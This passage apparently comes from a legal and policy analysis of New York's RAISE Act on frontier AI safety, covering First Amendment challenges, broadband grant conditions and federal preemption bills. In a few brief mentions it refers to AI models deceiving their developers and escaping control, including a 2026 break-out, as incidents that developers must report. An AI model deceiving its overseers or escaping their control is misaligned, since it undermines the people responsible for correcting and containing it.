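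The Second Circuit made a similar distinction in Volokh's case. New York's Hateful Conduct Law, which the legislature passed after a racist mass shooting in Buffalo, requires platforms to publish a policy on how they respond to reports of hateful conduct. The judges thought the wording was open to two readings. The law would pass under *Zauderer* if a platform could publish whatever moderation policy it had, but it would fail even intermediate scrutiny if the platform had to build its policy around the state's definition of hateful conduct, which covers a lot of lawful speech.

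The Second Circuit asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, which reading was right. In June 2026 the Court of Appeals chose the permissive one, with Judge Anthony Cannataro writing that platforms can comply without mentioning the state's definition, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* reports. Three of the seven judges dissented in part. Mann and Polster (2026), in *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct*, expect the Second Circuit to let the law take effect. In July the Second Circuit was still waiting for further briefs.

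X also sued New York in June 2025 over the Stop Hiding Hate Act, which is closer to the California law. Judge John Cronan dismissed the suit on 26 August 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026), Cronan held that the act requires companies only "to speak truthfully about their offerings". There seems to have been no appeal ruling. His decision is probably the most useful one New York has, but it doesn't bind other judges. It may also be hard to reconcile with the Second Circuit's view that a disclosure law based on the state's own contested categories would fail.

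### xAI's two cases

California also requires developers to post a summary of the data they used to train their models, covering twelve topics such as where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. The company argued that the law forced it to speak and to give away trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

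On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) includes long extracts from the ruling. Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer* because, he said, the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win later if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law went further than necessary.

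xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as quoted by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting a relaxed standard for laws like California's. The parties were still filing briefs in the summer, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled.

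Bernal's reasoning about consumers only partly helps New York. Someone choosing a chatbot to draft emails has little use for a summary of its bioweapons risk, and most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers. New York's best answer is the mercury case, where the labels were meant to keep mercury out of the environment as well as inform buyers.

xAI made two First Amendment arguments against Colorado's AI law, according to Barnes & Thornburg. It argued that the ban on algorithmic discrimination would force it to retrain or constrain Grok to fit the state's view of fairness. That argument has little force against the RAISE Act, which doesn't prescribe a model's answers. xAI also argued that Colorado's disclosure requirements compelled speech, and it could make the same argument against the RAISE Act.

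### Registration and incident reports

Registration is probably the New York disclosure duty least vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A company's name, addresses and principal owners are plain facts, and a judge would probably apply *Zauderer* or treat the filing as ordinary business regulation.

A large developer can't deploy a model in New York without registering, and the Second Circuit has recognised since 2001 that computer code can be speech. A company that publishes its model's weights could therefore argue that registration is a licence to speak. New York would answer that the developer only has to file a form and pay its share, and that DIGIT doesn't approve or reject the model.

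The confidential incident reports are nearly as safe from a First Amendment challenge. The law firm Alston & Bird compares them with existing reporting rules for workplaces, clinical trials and chemical plants. The required contents are mostly factual, so *Zauderer* probably applies. But the developer has to explain why the event qualifies, which can take some judgement when a model has deceived its developer without hurting anyone.

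Keeping disclosures confidential weakens the First Amendment objection, because the company doesn't have to tell the public anything, but it doesn't remove the objection. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors, even though California meant to keep the names private.

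This matters more for the confidential summaries of risk from internal use, because they contain the company's own judgements. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess the risks their services posed to children, a ruling that AEI, a Washington think tank, describes as a defeat for compelled speech. Those reports were also confidential, but they required companies to judge other people's speech, because they dealt with children's exposure to "harmful" but lawful content. New York asks companies what their own systems might do. A judge might well apply the *Central Hudson* test to New York's summaries, and the state would have a good chance of meeting it.

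### Published safety frameworks

The basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's release date and languages, should easily pass under *Zauderer*. The framework is harder to classify, because it resembles both versions of the Hateful Conduct Law that the Second Circuit considered.

Developers set their own risk thresholds and choose their own safeguards, a freedom the Second Circuit favoured in the permissive version. But they must cover ten topics and organise the document around the state's definition of catastrophic risk. The court objected to a state definition because it would shape how platforms chose which posts to carry. That choice is itself protected expression, while protecting model weights from theft is not. *Zauderer* therefore seems the more likely test for most of the framework, which would probably survive *Central Hudson* as well.

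The requirement that developers publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the framework requirement itself. The Ninth Circuit distinguished a company's policies from its reasons for them, and a judge who followed that distinction closely could strike down the justification requirement and leave the framework requirement in place.

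The RAISE Act also penalizes a large developer that breaks its own framework. Judge Jacobs, dissenting in Volokh's case, worried that New York's attorney general would punish platforms for departing from their published policies. The majority answered that the Hateful Conduct Law didn't allow that, but the RAISE Act does allow it for developers. New York could argue that this penalty regulates conduct, because leaving model weights unguarded after promising to guard them is more than speech, but the penalty still gives developers a reason to promise less.

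### Published risk assessments

The duty to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results is the most likely to face stricter review. Challengers would say that the summaries are opinions on a contested scientific question, and that New York chose the question by defining catastrophic risk. They could cite the glyphosate cases and the ruling on risks to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more wary of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works. They advise legislators to require facts rather than judgements.

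New York replies that it doesn't dictate what a company must conclude. The company assesses risk under its own framework and can report that it found almost none. It has to publish an account of the work it did, and whether it ran a test and what the test found are matters of fact. The act's good-faith exception also protects a company whose reasonable assessment turns out to be wrong.

That reply is fairly strong for factual test results, such as "the model answered 40 of 100 virology questions." It is weaker for conclusions such as "the remaining risk is acceptable," which is an opinion even if the company reached it freely. The Ninth Circuit also gave little weight to California's point that platforms had to report only their existing policies.

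Courts in New York would most plausibly review these summaries under *Central Hudson*, though strict scrutiny is a real possibility. Under *Central Hudson*, the state could easily show a sufficient interest. In 1996 the Second Circuit ruled against Vermont's labels for milk from hormone-treated cows because the state had offered little justification beyond consumer curiosity, and preventing mass deaths is a much stronger reason. Challengers would focus on whether New York needs to require publication, since the act already lets developers send their internal-use assessments to the state in confidence. New York could respond that publication lets outside researchers check the company's work, and that developers can black out trade secrets and dangerous details.

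The ban on false statements has a different weakness. States can punish fraud, but this ban covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, including statements to people who aren't buying anything. The good-faith exception covers only reasonable statements, so an executive who sincerely but unreasonably told a podcast that the company's model was harmless might expose the company to a penalty. The company would have a good defence, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that falsity alone doesn't strip a statement of protection. The state could much more easily defend applying the ban to a misleading safety report or advertisement.

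### Who would bring the claim

The developers required to make the disclosures are the natural plaintiffs, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported the RAISE Act, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before California enacted it. A company can still challenge a law it supported, but if it asked a judge for emergency relief, New York would quote its endorsements in response.

A trade association could spare its members some of that embarrassment by suing on their behalf. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represent large technology companies, challenged a Texas social media law before Texas could enforce it, in a Fifth Circuit case (2026). An association can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued, so a developer could support the case without being the named plaintiff.

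xAI has been more willing to sue under its own name. Yet SB 53 took effect on the same day as California's training data law, and xAI challenged only the training data law. It may care more about keeping its datasets secret than about publishing a safety framework, in which case the RAISE Act gives it less reason to sue.

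## The threat to withhold broadband money and other federal grants

The federal government can also pressure New York by withholding grants, without having to persuade a judge that the RAISE Act is unlawful. Trump's order covers both the money remaining in a federal broadband programme and discretionary grants, which agencies award by choice rather than by a formula set by Congress. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, considered these funding provisions the part of the order with the most potential to affect state AI laws. A year later, no state appears to have lost money because of an AI law.

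### How $21 billion came to be left over

Congress created the BEAD broadband programme in 2021 to bring fast internet to places that lack it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. The formula in the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment* gives each state at least $100 million. It divides the rest of the programme's $42.45 billion according to how many homes and businesses have no basic connection, and reserves a tenth of the total for places that are expensive to reach.

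Under President Biden, NTIA preferred fibre-optic cable, which is reliable but costly to lay. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped that preference and made every state hold a new round of bidding, in which the cheapest bid would win. More of the work went to satellite and wireless companies, and costs fell. *The $21 Billion Question*, an analysis of plans from 49 states and three territories, found that they used 47.3 percent of their money on average, leaving about $21 billion in total.

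People in the field call this money "non-deployment funds", because the 2021 law lets states spend BEAD money on more than building networks. Under the original rules, states could use it for job training, telehealth, cybersecurity and digital skills, according to StateScoop's *NTIA delays releasing guidance on how states can use ‘nondeployment’ BEAD funds*. But in June 2025 NTIA withdrew its approval of all such plans and promised new guidance, which the states are still waiting for.

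New York could lose this remainder if Commerce put the RAISE Act on its list, but it would keep its money for building networks. Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, also requires NTIA to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects. That requirement is probably meant to address court challenges, since courts consider whether a grant condition is related to the grant.

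### New York's share

New York's allocation is $664,618,251. The state plans to spend $287,240,266 of it to connect 52,982 homes and businesses, according to NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal New York Overview* (2026), which uses figures from December 2025. That leaves about $377.4 million, or 57 percent of the allocation.

The money for building networks looks secure. New York was one of the 46 states whose plans had final federal approval by 24 April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Approval Clears $319M for North Carolina Broadband Projects* (2026). Telecompetitor's *New York details its $542M broadband plan, including $287M in BEAD awards* reports that the state has since begun carrying out its plan.

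On 19 December 2025, the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act, 17 Democrats from the New York congressional delegation (2025) gave a lower figure for the remainder. They wrote to Lutnick and Arielle Roth, the head of NTIA, that New York stood to lose at least $273.52 million. They had taken the number from an online tracker in November, so NTIA's later figure is probably better. They feared that NTIA would keep the leftover money from every state, whatever its laws, and their letter doesn't mention AI. They wanted to spend New York's share on cheaper subscriptions, devices and training, and noted that about 1.83 million New Yorkers have no broadband subscription at home.

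The $377 million is roughly 0.15 percent of New York's budget of about $254 billion for the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, and the state could lose it only once. The threat is unlikely to make Hochul give up a law she has just hired people to run. When Congress was considering a similar threat in 2025, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, pointed out that states like California and New York "can afford to take a pass", while small conservative states with large rural populations need the money.

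The loss would matter more to the people the money was meant for, many of whom are poor, elderly or disabled. The lost money would also exceed what New York is getting to build networks.

### When a grant condition is lawful

Congress can use grants to get states to adopt policies. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court said that Congress must state a condition clearly, that the condition should relate to the purpose of the money, and that pressure must not turn into compulsion. The drinking-age condition met all three requirements because Congress had spelled it out in the statute, young drunk drivers are a danger on highways, and South Dakota could afford to refuse.

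The Supreme Court rejected a funding condition in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had told states to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, or risk losing all the Medicaid money they already received. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "a gun to the head" because a typical state could have lost more than 10 percent of its budget, whereas South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987).

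Bullock thinks the BEAD condition is arguably coercive too. A poor rural state might be able to show that, but coercion is probably New York's weakest argument, because the state would have to claim that it couldn't refuse a sum equal to 0.15 percent of its budget.

New York has a better argument that the condition is unclear. The 2021 law's provisions on dividing the money, approving plans and taking money back do not mention AI, so New York had no warning that it could lose part of its allocation over a safety law.

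It could also argue that the condition is unrelated to broadband. The RAISE Act applies to companies that train frontier models, and OpenAI publishing a safety framework has no obvious effect on whether a house in the Adirondacks gets a connection. Bullock finds the link in Trump's order hard to take seriously. The best argument for the link is that AI services increase demand for fast internet, so laws that slow AI down make networks less worth building. But the same argument would let NTIA attach conditions about online shopping, video streaming or nearly anything else people do online.

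### What Congress told NTIA to do

There is a more basic objection, which is that the condition came from Trump and not from Congress.

The BEAD statute requires NTIA to check whether a state's final plan uses the money for permitted purposes, is in the public interest and serves the aims of the law. If NTIA approves the plan, as it has New York's, it "shall make available" the rest of the state's allocation. NTIA can take money back from a state that breaks the rules for passing grants on to companies, performs badly, or spends wastefully or fraudulently, but having an AI law is not a ground for doing so.

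The administration could reply that "public interest" is a broad phrase. It could also say that it approved New York's plan only for networks, and owes the state nothing more until it approves other uses. The statute does leave NTIA some choice, because the permitted uses include "any use determined necessary by the Assistant Secretary", who is Roth. New York would probably need Roth's agreement to spend the money on cybersecurity training, for example. But the statute separately permits spending on "broadband adoption", including affordable devices, which covers most of what the delegation asked for.

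If a state doesn't use its full allocation by the deadline, NTIA must share the unused money among other states with approved plans. So New York's $377 million could end up in Texas or Ohio. New York would presumably object that NTIA had prevented it from using the money.

In the summer of 2025, Congress also considered tying some BEAD money to state AI laws but dropped the idea. Judges usually give little weight to failed bills, but this history makes it harder to argue that the 2021 law already allowed such a condition.

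### Recent rulings, and the difficulty of suing

Federal judges have ruled against the administration over similar grant conditions. In 2025 the Department of Transportation required states that took its grants to help enforce federal immigration law. That November a judge in Rhode Island held that the department had exceeded its statutory powers, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions, as Bullock recounts. Another judge in Rhode Island had reached a similar result in September in *Illinois v. FEMA*, which concerned immigration conditions on disaster and security grants. Neither decision binds other courts.

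The Second Circuit has been more sympathetic to the government. In 2020, during Trump's first term, it let the Justice Department attach immigration conditions to policing grants, in a case that New York had brought. Several other appeals courts had ruled the opposite way on the same grants. The policing statute let the attorney general make applicants certify that they would comply with applicable federal laws, and the Second Circuit read that power broadly. The administration would have trouble using the same reasoning for BEAD, because there is no federal law on frontier AI safety for New York to comply with.

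NTIA's decisions on BEAD are especially hard to challenge in court. Bullock points out that Congress exempted them from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. Congress also barred judges from overturning them unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. New York could argue that these protections don't cover a decision NTIA had no power to make, but courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances.

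In August 2025, in a case about cancelled medical research grants, the Supreme Court indicated that a claim to get grant money back probably belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States. It also indicated that an ordinary federal court can review the policy behind the cancellations. New York might therefore do better to challenge NTIA's notice than to sue for the $377 million.

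Bullock gives states "at least a decent chance" of winning such a suit. New York seems to have the better reading of the statute, but its main difficulty may be getting a court to consider that reading. The state also has nothing to challenge yet, because NTIA hasn't issued the notice.

### Grants in exchange for a promise not to enforce

The order's instruction on discretionary grants could put much more money at risk. Bullock estimates that the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants. This part of the order covers any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, so an agency could ask a state not to enforce its law during the grant period even before Commerce issues its overdue list. Trump set no deadline for agencies to review their grants.

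Suppose an agency offered New York $10 million for a three-year project starting in July 2027, on condition that the state not enforce the RAISE Act. To accept, New York would have to promise not to enforce the act until mid-2030. Hochul would almost certainly decline. The state would face real pressure only if many agencies added the same condition at once, or if one added it to a grant the state could hardly do without.

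Such a promise wouldn't repeal the act. Developers would still have to publish their frameworks and report incidents, and New York could go back to enforcing it when the grant ended. It also isn't clear who could make the promise. The governor's agencies sign most grant agreements, and the governor controls the department that houses DIGIT, but voters elect the attorney general separately. Attorney General Letitia James might well argue that another office's grant agreement can't stop her from suing.

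The legal position would vary by grant. Most discretionary grants lack BEAD's special protection from legal challenge, so a state could ask a court to strike down the condition as arbitrary. But where Congress has given an agency almost full discretion over whom to fund, a state that never received a grant has a weaker claim than one with a fixed allocation. No agency appears to have imposed such a condition over an AI law so far.

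### A year of delays

NTIA held three public listening sessions on the leftover broadband money in February 2026 and received 188 written comments. In early March, it postponed its guidance on how states could spend the money, a few days before it was due. It also missed the March deadline for the notice about AI laws.

Roth testified to a House subcommittee on 30 June that the spending guidance would come "this summer". When Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, asked about the AI condition, Roth said NTIA had made "no final decision" but that the result would comply with the law, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Matsui, who co-sponsors a bill to repeal Trump's order, replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

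On 3 September NTIA said it will let states hold another round of bidding to reach homes and businesses that the earlier plans missed, but it left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). A policy institute at New York Law School estimated that the round could use between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion, StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds* reports. That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion nationally.

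The new round slightly weakens the threat to New York because it pays for networks, and the order makes listed states ineligible only for non-deployment funds. New York could presumably spend some of its remainder through the round even if Commerce listed the RAISE Act. But Jeff Lopez, the head of New Mexico's broadband office, says NTIA is running the round under a part of the law that gives it more discretion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FBA, Benton Pleased By New BEAD Round, Electric Co-ops Want ‘Course Correction’*. NTIA might claim that this discretion lets it add conditions.

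The day after the announcement, NTIA said that more guidance wasn't coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). On 30 September, senators complained about the wait (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). NTIA doesn't appear to have published the guidance or the AI notice since. The new bidding round could take nine months (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). If NTIA waits for the round to finish before deciding what to do with the rest of the money, New York may not hear until June 2027, five months after the RAISE Act takes effect.

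States without AI laws are waiting too, so the delay isn't a punishment for having them. That may limit how long the administration can withhold the money. Republican senators from Nebraska, Kansas and Maine were among those who asked NTIA to release some of it for another round.

### California's acceptance under protest

States in the BEAD program already agree not to enforce certain state laws, though these concern broadband and not AI. Under terms that NTIA updated in November 2025, each state agrees not to enforce rules on broadband prices or net neutrality (the equal treatment of all websites and apps by internet providers) against companies that receive BEAD money. In a memo titled *BEAD Subgrantees*, NTIA tells those companies that this promise gives them an enforceable contractual right.

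New York has accepted its federal money for broadband networks, so it has probably already made the kind of promise that Trump wants agencies to seek on AI. As written, that promise seems to cover the state's Affordable Broadband Act, whose price caps survived a lawsuit by internet providers in 2024.

California was the last state to accept the broadband money. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 the state took $1.4 billion to connect 270,000 people, while saying it stood by its net neutrality law. Consumer advocates had urged Governor Gavin Newsom to refuse. One group, Public Knowledge, estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion by 2040. The state's utilities commission wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility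 Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration isn't giving the letter much weight.

California has only postponed the dispute. If it enforces its net neutrality law against a company with BEAD money, the company could sue for breach of the promise, or NTIA could try to take the money back. The Commerce Department may enforce the terms strictly. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* reports that at a Senate hearing in February, Lutnick rejected a request from SpaceX, one of the programme's biggest winners, for looser monitoring of its performance.

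If an agency offered New York a discretionary grant with an AI condition, the state could follow California's example by signing, objecting in writing, and continuing to enforce the RAISE Act until someone sued. But it might have to repay the grant, and a clear promise about a named law would be harder to explain away than vague terms about broadband.

The same tactic wouldn't work for the leftover broadband money, because the order makes listed states ineligible without offering them an agreement to sign. If Commerce listed the RAISE Act, New York would have to win in court, change the law or wait for an administration with a different policy.

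## What Congress has proposed and how each bill would treat New York's law

Congress has never barred states from regulating frontier AI safety, which is a problem for the lawsuits, agency proceedings and grant conditions in Trump's order. Congress could do so in a sentence, since its power over interstate commerce covers AI models that companies sell nationwide. If that sentence clearly covered the RAISE Act, a developer could cite it in court without proving that the act burdens commerce or arguing that an older statute implicitly overrides it.

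Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not give orders to state legislatures. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) when it struck down a federal ban on states legalising sports betting. A preemption clause satisfies the rule if it gives companies a right to be free of state rules, as the airline clause does. A bill that also sets federal duties for developers should easily satisfy it.

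Congress has struggled to agree on language preempting state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. An attempt to put preemption in that year's defence bill also failed.

### The White House recommendations of 20 March

In March 2026 the White House published the legislative recommendation that Trump had ordered in December. It is not binding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws "that impose undue burdens" and create one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones" (eWeek, *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*). The White House also asked Congress to preempt state laws that regulate AI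 development, according to Alston & Bird.

"Undue burdens" is about as vague as "onerous" was in the order. "AI development" is a more serious threat to New York's law, because much of the RAISE Act concerns how companies test and protect models before release. Crossan and colleagues list child safety, free speech and workforce readiness among the priorities, but not catastrophic risk. Congress could have followed the advice by overriding New York's law and putting nothing similar in its place.

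Republicans hadn't settled on a single plan, either. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had released a draft of the Trump America AI Act, which Alston & Bird found broadly similar but different on copyright and developers' liability. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* describes it as one of several competing approaches. In *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor expected the recommendations to shape federal legislation, and the next major draft did remove states' authority over AI development. But it replaced state rules with strict federal duties, of which the White House has been sceptical, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

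### The June draft and its three-year bar

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, with two more sponsors from each party. Members circulate discussion drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI, compares the draft's transparency and incident-reporting duties with those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

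Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop states from "establish[ing], continu[ing] in effect, or enforc[ing]" any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. The phrase "continu[ing] in effect" extends the ban to laws already enacted. "Development" means what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model.

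The RAISE Act regulates both stages, so the draft would have split it:

- New York would lose most of the framework requirement, since most of the ten topics concern work before release.
- Developers owe the transparency report when they release a model, so New York could call it a rule about deployment. A developer would reply that the risk summaries in it describe tests done beforehand.
- Incident reports would depend on the model. New York could ask about one already on sale, but not about one that escaped control during training.
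- New York could no longer stop an unregistered company from developing a model, but it could probably still stop one from deploying or operating it.

The draft is less clear about the quarterly summaries on internal use, because it defines deployment as making a model "available for use" without specifying to whom. New York could regulate internal use if a company's own staff count, since that use would come after deployment, but not if only outsiders count, since it would then be part of development.

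The sponsors don't seem to have wanted this split. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the RAISE Act and its counterparts in California and Illinois, meaning that their main duties would become federal ones, which state attorneys general could help enforce. It lists California's training data law separately, as one the draft would preempt, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes that law as perhaps the most notable one to be preempted. But section 121 has no separate category for federalised laws. New York could not enforce its own version of a duty concerning development, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws.

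The bar would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. New York could then presumably have resumed enforcing the RAISE Act without passing it again, because preemption suspends a state law rather than repealing it. Trahan's office presented the expiry date as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

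### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced H.R. 9925, which has a different preemption clause. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day and no later action.

The federal duties in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) are very close to New York's. Large developers would publish a framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send quarterly summaries on internal use, all to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The registration clause looks copied from New York's law. It forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model "in whole or in part" without a current disclosure statement. That phrase makes sense in New York's law because "in New York State" follows it, but it means very little without those words.

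Some of the duties go further than New York's. Large developers would need an annual independent audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Section 9(b) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The preemption is narrower for California's training data law, which is mostly unrelated to catastrophes, but it is arguably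 worse for New York than the June draft, because the three areas cover nearly everything the RAISE Act does and the ban has no expiry date.

#### Whether "new" would spare a law already enacted

New York would argue that its obligations aren't new, because Hochul signed the amended act four months before the bill was introduced. The sponsors also had wording in June that plainly covered existing laws, and they removed it. On this reading, section 9(b) would still have an effect, because it would stop other states from passing their own RAISE Acts.

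A developer would point to the word "enforce", which suggests that Congress also had existing laws in mind. It could also read "new" as meaning additional to the federal duties, whatever the date of the state law. Finally, it could cite the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), which describes the clause as "aimed at" state frontier safety laws and gives New York's as an example.

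Such a summary isn't part of the statute, and many judges now give it little weight. New York couldn't rely much on the presumption against preemption either, because the Supreme Court said in 2016 that the presumption doesn't apply when a statute has an express preemption clause. The case would depend on how the court read one adjective. New York's reading is more natural, but the sponsors clearly meant to displace the act and could remove the doubt by deleting the word in committee.

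Even if New York won, DIGIT could not add reporting requirements after the federal bill passed, because they would be new by any definition.

#### Registration and assessments

If section 9(b) covers existing laws, the next question is whether each New York duty falls within one of the three areas. Frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports plainly do. The summaries on internal use probably do too, because the first area includes telling a state the results of testing a model for catastrophic risk.

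The bill names registration, oddly, in its second area, which covers outside checks on whether a developer complies with safety requirements, "including any requirement" that it obtain registration as a condition of releasing a model. New York could argue that this bars states from requiring outside checks but not registration itself, and that a list of owners and addresses has nothing to do with reducing catastrophic risk. A judge might accept that, but the state would more likely lose, because the clause closely describes New York's rule and the bill includes a very similar federal register.

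The duty to pay New York's assessments, which cover DIGIT's costs, may well fall outside all three areas, because payment isn't a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Keeping the assessments would do New York little good, though, since hardly any of the scheme they fund would remain.

The duty to follow one's own framework is similar. Guarding model weights is conduct, not disclosure, but if New York can't require the framework, a developer may not have one to violate.

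The table shows how both texts would apply to New York's law. The third column is based on the assumption that the word "new" doesn't protect the RAISE Act, and the last column compares New York's duties with those in the July bill.

| RAISE Act duty | June draft (three years) | FRONTIER Act, July (no expiry) | Which is stricter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Mostly displaced | Displaced | FRONTIER Act, which adds audits |
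| Transparency report | Disputed | Displaced | FRONTIER Act, which also fines smaller developers |
| Incident reports | Displaced before deployment | Displaced | FRONTIER Act, which requires harm less often |
| Internal-use summaries | Unclear | Probably displaced | About equal |
| Registration | Partly displaced | Probably displaced | FRONTIER Act, at $10,000 a day against $1,000 |
| Payment of costs | Unclear | May survive | About equal |
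| Ban on false statements | Partly displaced | Disputed | New York, which covers more than transparency reports |

The most important difference is the definition of an incident. Under the July bill, a developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if it hurt nobody. That would cover the kind of break-out that happened in 2026, which New York's definition might not.

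#### What New York would keep, and when

Attorney General Letitia James could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers for federal penalties, but her case would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. DIGIT would have no such role. James could still use general laws against fraud, because the bill preserves state laws that don't target AI developers.

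The bill would displace state law before most of its own duties began. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, New York would have to stop enforcing any displaced duties that day. The under secretary would have until 28 August to set up a channel for incident reports, and developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish frameworks and register. Licensed verification would start even later. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls this delay a serious gap and also objects that the preemption never expires. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had warned of the same risk in June comments on a blueprint for a federal framework.

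Delaying section 9 until the federal duties are in force would easily fix the gap. A less obvious problem is that the under secretary could raise the bill's computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Federal rules could therefore come to cover fewer companies over time, and New York couldn't regulate the ones that were no longer covered.

### The changes of 19 November

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revisions would change the federal standard from a maximum to a minimum, displacing weaker state laws but keeping stricter ones. It isn't clear whether Obernolte has accepted the change.

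How much of New York's law a federal floor would protect depends largely on how the two laws are compared. If they are compared duty by duty and the federal duties stay as they were in July, New York would keep its broader ban on false statements and perhaps its coverage of some companies. For example, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent only $300 million on AI over three years would count as large under New York's law but not under the federal bill. New York's incident definition and registration penalty would be weaker than the federal versions and could be preempted. If each law is instead judged as a whole, the entire RAISE Act might be preempted because it doesn't require audits.

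By default, judges compare a state's rule with federal law when a company that the state is trying to fine argues that federal law displaces the rule. Under that approach, the RAISE Act would stay in force until a court ruled otherwise, but the litigation could take years, and courts could reach different answers for New York and California.

Congress can instead give the decision to an agency. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on financial privacy, a federal agency decides whether a state's rule protects consumers better than the federal one. California has long needed a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency to set its own car emission standards, and the first Trump administration withdrew one. If the final text gave this job to the new under secretary, the Commerce Department, which Trump told to list onerous state laws, would decide whether New York's law survives.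 New York's law would be much safer under a clause that kept it in force unless a court found it weaker than the federal law.

Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy published an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the outline. An outline has no operative clause, so the bill's effect on the RAISE Act will depend on its drafting.

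### The case for one rule and the case for the states

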